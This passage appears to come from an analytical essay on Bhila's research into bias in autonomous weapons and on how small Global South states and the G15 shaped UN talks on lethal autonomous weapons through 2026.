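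This was a partial success for the states Bhila had sided with, since Mexico had asked for "prevent" in 2023. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair replaced "detect, correct or mitigate" with the new phrase. The same late change removed a reference to AI models, so the clause can also cover bias in simpler software.

The word "unintended" in the clause remains a problem. Bode and Bhila allow that there may be a technical reason for it, since every AI system is biased in the sense that it gives some features more weight than others. They object that this reading neglects the political side, in which particular groups suffer more. The clause also does not cover intended bias, such as when an army instructs its software to treat young men from one region as suspects.

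Article 36 commented on a version of the text that used "harmful bias", a better term because it describes the effect and not the motive. The organisation regards harmful bias as mainly a problem of systems that target people, and automation bias as a completely different issue. It is right that the two have different causes, since an operator can trust fair software too much, and a cautious operator may still receive biased advice. But Bode and Bhila are right that the two make each other worse, since an operator who never questions the software won't catch its bias.

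The GGE on LAWS draft also advises states to restrict the weapons to military objects. If harmful bias is mainly a problem in targeting people, this may be the most effective measure against it. A weapon designed to detect only tanks would not have to classify faces or voices. Some bias could remain, for instance if software mistook civilian pickup trucks common in one region for military vehicles, but developers would have a much narrower problem to solve.

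Stop Killer Robots proposed replacing the phrase with "algorithmic bias" in March 2026 and warned that states can mitigate bias but not eliminate it. No government could therefore fully keep a promise to "prevent" it. The submission Bhila co-wrote in May 2024 would ban any weapon containing algorithmic bias. If no system is free of bias, that rule would ban every AI weapon that selects people, but the rest of the submission assumes that states will regulate some of them. A workable rule would have to limit the difference in error rates between groups, and no state appears to have proposed such a limit.

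Such a limit would require tests, which are also disputed. In September 2026 Mexico's delegate argued that possible algorithmic bias was a reason to test weapons in realistic conditions, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots had cautioned that simulations can only indicate how simple, predictable systems will behave. Simulations can also miss bias because they contain only the people their designers thought to include, so developers who had never heard of Ndau would not test for it.

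The revised draft report that the chair circulated that week still contained safeguards on bias. Armenia's delegate welcomed this, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Even a strong clause on bias would therefore not cover the software that Bode and Bhila wrote about, which recommends targets to an officer.

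### The "kill cloud" conference

Bhila's next publication on military software was a report on the conference "Investigating the Kill Cloud". The Disruption Network Lab, a Berlin organisation that brings together whistleblowers, artists and researchers, held it from 29 November to 1 December 2024. The event was close to Bhila's own research group, as his supervisor, Jutta Weber, helped the Lab's director, Tatiana Bazzichelli, plan the programme, and Weber's Paderborn project was a partner.

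Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, whistleblowers from the American drone programme, introduced the term "kill cloud" in 2021. According to the Disruption Network Lab's *Investigating the Kill Cloud* (2024), they meant a fast-growing global network used to dominate every domain of war, including space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. They thought the public's fascination with drones had hidden this larger system. The name plays on "kill chain", the military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

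Ling, a former technical sergeant in the US Air Force, presented a paper at the conference, *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare* (2024), which drew on her own experience and on unclassified documents. One of her examples, discussed alongside the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655, was Aegis, a naval weapon system that can fire by itself once a person has activated it and a target meets set criteria. The whistleblower advocate Naomi Colvin also presented research, as did Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, which combines government datasets with journalism and leaks. The artist Joana Moll performed a lecture about how online advertisers track people.

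Weber chaired a panel with the academics Lucy Suchman, Elke Schwarz, Marijn Hoijtink and Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud. Another panel covered automated surveillance and targeted killing in Gaza, with Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty Tech, the journalist and researcher Sophia Goodfriend and the legal researcher Khalil Dewan. Disruption Network Lab listed no speaker from a defence ministry or an arms company.

In *Investigating the kill cloud*, Bhila (2025) adopts much of the speakers' outlook. His reference to the network's "colonial overtones" follows Ling and Westmoreland, whose work the organisers had already described in those terms. His complaint about a "culture of experimentation with human lives" is closer to his own campaigning, since he had asked the UN months earlier to stop armies from testing autonomous weapons in fragile communities.

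He also says himself that the kill cloud has quickly replaced the kill chain, in which people analyse the data and make the decisions. This overstates the change, because in the systems he described with Bode, people still receive the recommendations and approve attacks, even if they do so badly. It would be more accurate to describe the kill cloud as the network through which armies now run their kill chains.

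Bhila's other main argument is that secrecy in automated warfare is "closely constitutive of impunity, war crimes, and arbitrary killing". *Kill Cloud* (2025), a short notice from the German antimilitarist organisation IMI, quotes this argument. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking who a system misidentifies and how often, which is one reason Bhila had to base his case about biased weapons on photo labels and translation tools. Armies do have legitimate reasons to hide some information about their weapons, and secrecy alone does not make a killing unlawful.

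## 2024 to 2026: how small states influence the talks

Bhila's work on bias is mostly about how automated weapons could harm people in the Global South. *Strained missions* examines what hinders the diplomats who try to prevent that harm, and how some of them still influence the talks. Bhila interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva between May and December 2023. Four represented African states, three Asian states, two Latin American states, and one a Middle Eastern state that had been through years of conflict. He promised them anonymity and does not name their countries.

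He combined the interviews with his in-person and online observations of the GGE's sessions and with recordings from 2017 onwards, then sorted the material by theme.

Each of the ten states had a single diplomat in Geneva for disarmament. All the interviewees raised the problem of small delegations, but this is less striking because Bhila interviewed only people in that position. The study leaves out states with no mission in Geneva, which probably have the hardest time. He did speak to people who were not enthusiasts, including one diplomat whose priority was nuclear disarmament and who called even thinking about autonomous weapons "far-fetched".

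### Which states are small

Bhila defines small states by power rather than population. A state in the Global South counts as small if it meets at least three of six conditions: it is less militarised than Western states, lacks the protection of an alliance like NATO, has a vulnerable economy, has long been marginalised by the international system, has little influence in foreign policy, and has fragile internal politics.

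Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, easily meets this definition. So do Argentina and Colombia, and nearly every other state in the Global South would too, so the definition is too loose to explain much. The condition about alliances also fits poorly with the group of states he admires most, since Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and the Philippines has a mutual defence treaty with the United States.

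He is right about population, though. Singapore has fewer people than Sierra Leone, but it is rich, has an AI industry and wants different things. In September 2026 its delegate warned that a premature treaty would be ineffective if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. The warning appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

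### What holds the diplomats back

Most of these governments have no policy on AI or autonomous weapons for their diplomats to apply, and the diplomats have no specialists to ask. One interviewee told Bhila that many capitals are 12 or 14 hours away by plane and that their governments cannot send one expert, let alone eight. The diplomat has to become the expert and then persuade the government at home that the subject is worth the effort. Improvising is risky. When an African diplomat in New York raised gender inequality in disarmament, officials in the capital called with a strong warning about introducing new concepts.

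Governments dealing with debt, insurgencies and underdevelopment also have more urgent concerns. The phrase "bread and butter" came up in three of the interviews. Some states respond by specialising. One diplomat gave the example of Barbados, which concentrates on climate change and can influence those negotiations. A state's absence from the GGE may therefore be sensible, even if Bhila thinks it will harm the state later.

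Dependence on powerful partners also limits what small states say. At one GGE session, a diplomat told Bhila that the delegation had its own thoughts but was "waiting to see what our partners think". According to Bhila, it could not take a position until China and Russia had made theirs clear. In some interviews he also heard that small states avoid raising certain issues about autonomous weapons in exchange for support on trade and development. This is his most serious finding, because it would mean that powerful states can use this support to keep small states quiet in the GGE. It is also the hardest to check, because he describes no specific bargain.

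Finally, small states' diplomats have a heavy workload. A delegate from "one of the producer countries" once asked a small state's diplomat which paragraph of the GGE's report they were responsible for. The diplomat was responsible for the whole report, along with several other disarmament subjects. Diplomats also rotate between postings, so each successor has to learn the subject.

The same problem came up in September 2026, when states discussed how to continue the talks. The United States wanted more sessions each year and subgroups for specific legal or technical issues, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama, citing the crowded disarmament calendar, wanted no more than five days of meetings a year if the GGE was only going to repeat earlier discussions. Subgroups may work well for drafting technical text, but a state with only one diplomat at the talks could not attend two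 that met at the same time.

### The G15 and the large blocs

Bhila mainly argues that small groups of experts achieve more in these talks than large political blocs. In 2017 and 2018, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, which was formed by states that refused to take sides in the Cold War, issued statements supporting regulation. Bhila thinks such blocs have become places for pledging solidarity and offer little when states draft law. One interviewee said that the chairing state takes the previous statement and changes a few things. Another said that the members have no common position on disarmament.

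India, Cuba and Singapore all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, but their delegates took different positions at the September 2026 meeting. Cuba's delegate wanted to negotiate a new protocol. India's wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology, while Singapore's was open to more work on legal and technical questions before any treaty. Bhila had called "Global South" a nearly useless category in 2023, and no one could have predicted any of these positions from it.

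The G15 began in 2020, when Costa Rica, Panama and the Philippines started to present common positions. They agreed that there should be a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Peru, El Salvador and Uruguay joined them, then Palestine, Ecuador, Sierra Leone and Argentina. These ten states submitted a joint working paper in 2021. By January 2024, Kazakhstan, Guatemala, Nigeria, Colombia and the Dominican Republic had also joined, bringing the total to 15.

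That total makes the group look more stable than it was. Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru signed the 2021 paper but not the 2022 joint proposal, which Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria signed instead. The group seems to have been a pool of like-minded states, with a different subset sponsoring each document.

This helped because diplomats who each cover every disarmament subject can share the drafting and support each other in the room. The GGE works by consensus, so a good technical argument can also matter more than it would before a vote. An interviewee told Bhila that American delegates took Palestine's one-woman delegation "very seriously" because of the quality of her arguments.

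But the comparison with the blocs is not quite fair, because states joined the G15 already agreeing on a treaty, whereas the African Group has to speak for all its members, including those that disagree or have no view. A small group can also write a good text, but it takes a large coalition to show that the opponents are a minority. By August 2026, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Sixty-six of them were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

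### Whether the G15 moved the major powers

Bhila writes that the group's proposed treaty text, draft Protocol VI, "obliged" the big powers to submit their own draft articles, which were closer to a treaty in form than their earlier papers. His evidence is a single interview on 25 September 2023, in which a diplomat called the draft articles "the American way of extending their hand". The diplomat also noticed "a more ethical flavour" in the GGE's reports.

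This is one person's interpretation of another government's motives. Readers cannot tell whether the diplomat came from a G15 state and was describing the group's own success. Bhila also does not say when the two texts were submitted, so the G15's may not have come first. Even if the G15 did prompt the Americans to write draft articles, the Americans might have been trying to prevent a treaty by restating existing law in the form of one. In November 2026 the United States was still proposing voluntary guidelines. The claim may be true, but confirming it would require the dates of the drafts and an account from someone on the American side.

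There is better evidence of movement among the states in between. Bhila cites an interview from the same day in which a diplomat said that Mexico, Chile and Brazil were "veering towards" voluntary measures, and speculated that they might want defensive autonomous weapons themselves. Two years later, Brazil delivered a joint statement in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Mexico and Brazil also joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations before the November 2026 review conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

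The G15 may have helped persuade Mexico and Brazil, though they could also have changed position for their own reasons. Panama was the only G15 member among the seven. The push for a treaty had spread beyond small southern states, which improves its chances but makes it harder to tell how much of the push is due to the G15.

### Human control as a value in itself

The G15's most ambitious idea, as Bhila presents it, is that human control over warfare has value in itself, whether or not it helps an army to spare civilians. When the group joined the debate, states were arguing about whether international humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia agreed that it fully does, and concluded that nothing needed to change. Their position is hard to attack if human control matters only as a means of obeying that law, because a weapon that could obey the law on its own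 would not need human control.

The two views can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose tests showed that an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target 2 times in 100, while human crews did so 5 times in 100. An army that valued human control only as a way to follow the law would have a reason to remove the crew. The G15 would still want people in control, even though more civilians might die.

Bhila correctly observes that ethics has historically shaped international law, but he does not explain why control should outweigh lives. A defender could say that somebody should bear responsibility for every decision to kill, or could doubt the error rates, since they would come from armies that want the weapons and do not let outsiders check. That doubt is a strong practical reason for caution, but it would no longer apply if the figures proved accurate, so it does not show that control matters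 in itself.

He adds that the goal is peace rather than "civilised violence". Human control would not bring peace, since humans have controlled the weapons in nearly every war in history.

The argument is still politically useful. At the September 2026 meeting, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons had big advantages for humanitarian law and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations transcript. States could make that reply to a treaty that required human control only to uphold humanitarian law.

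### From victims to makers of norms

*Strained missions* spends more space on obstacles than on achievements. Bhila (2026) instead emphasises the agency of the "postcolonial subject" in *Decentring the governance of AI in the military*, an article for the journal *AI and Ethics*. He objects that debates about military AI treat this subject as secondary, either a victim or somebody obscure. He wants to show that such people provide real-world examples of how AI is used in the military, create knowledge about it and help to make the norms that govern it.

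This is a useful correction, partly of his own work. In his examples of bias, a robot mistakes wrestlers for fighters and translation software calls a son a thief. These people only suffer the errors, so the lone diplomat who has to answer a room full of specialists illustrates agency much better.

The idea that people show agency by providing examples is harder to accept. If an army tests a drone on a village, the village becomes an example of military AI without having done anything, and calling that agency could make harm look like participation. The villagers show agency if they document the attack, go to court or persuade their government to raise it in Geneva.

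The claim of "norm-making" also needs to be tested. Ingvild Bode had already applied the term to these states in the title of a 2019 article on the Global South and autonomous weapons, which Bhila cites in *Strained missions*. But Bode's later project, AutoNorms, found that armed forces were setting their own norms outside the talks. A state can therefore introduce an idea that everyone in Geneva discusses without changing what armies do. The text that the GGE adopted in September 2026 at least shows which of the G15's ideas were included.

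### What survived in the GGE's final report

The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on that text, which is not binding. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, requires "control and human judgment", and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The "two-tier" structure of prohibitions and regulations survived at least in outline. In the United Nations transcript, France's delegate said that the report confirmed the structure, but Cuba's regretted that it did not reflect it. Brazil said that the report contains prohibitions but that earlier drafts had stated them more clearly, which helps to explain the disagreement.

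According to Brazil, the final version does not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In August, the ICRC (2026) had singled out the draft's version of this rule because it gave effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The final version also dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability.

The chair described control and human judgement as a requirement for complying with international law, a narrower view of human control than the G15 had sought. Panama, one of the group's founders, regretted that the report left out ethical considerations. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that it understood the wording on control to set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not to require constant, direct human control.

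The word order in "control and human judgment" matters because "human" describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that a machine may exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both words. The word "meaningful" was also gone. Campaigners had included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in the title of a side event that week (UNODA, 2026).

Many of the losses came late. According to the United Nations transcript of the Thursday meeting, the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Armenia regretted that the same draft did not address transfers of the weapons or their diversion, a danger that small states had raised in most of their proposals. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental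 changes at the last minute. On the Friday, the chair stopped the clock and reconvened the meeting at 7.30 p.m., the kind of late sitting Bhila had complained about in 2023.

Panama or Cuba could have vetoed the weakened report. But a veto is much more useful to a state that prefers no new rules, such as Russia, which keeps the situation it wants by blocking a text. Panama would have lost three years of work. Bhila similarly writes that blocking a report does the United States and Russia no political harm and gives them time. This difference explains the result better than a lack of expertise does, because by 2026 the small states' diplomats knew the text very well.

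It is less clear whether the clause on preventing and mitigating "unintended bias" survived. It was still in the draft on the Thursday. A week later, Mexico's delegate said that Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on preventing bias. His remark does not establish that a weak clause survived, because in the same sentence he asked for a more robust result on traceability, which Brazil said had been removed completely. Either way, states did not get the explicit protection against racial and gender bias that several of them had sought since 2019.

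### The talks after the review conference

At the preparatory meeting, Panama, the Philippines and Colombia asked for a mandate to negotiate. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the review conference's committee on autonomous weapons, was more careful and wanted a bold mandate that could also win broad support. In November they got an agreement to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, ABC News reported. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026 and leaves office at the end of the year.

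The G15's central aim, a legally binding instrument, is therefore still possible, but no state has to accept one. The Security Council's permanent members are less united against it than *Strained missions* suggests. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, although it would also settle for less.

A majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations without Russia's consent, and the 25 African states outside the CCW would be full participants. The Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, and in May 2025 it held consultations in New York open to all UN members. But some states that support a treaty might not vote to negotiate it outside Geneva. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the convention because it thought competing forums would deepen the divisions between states.
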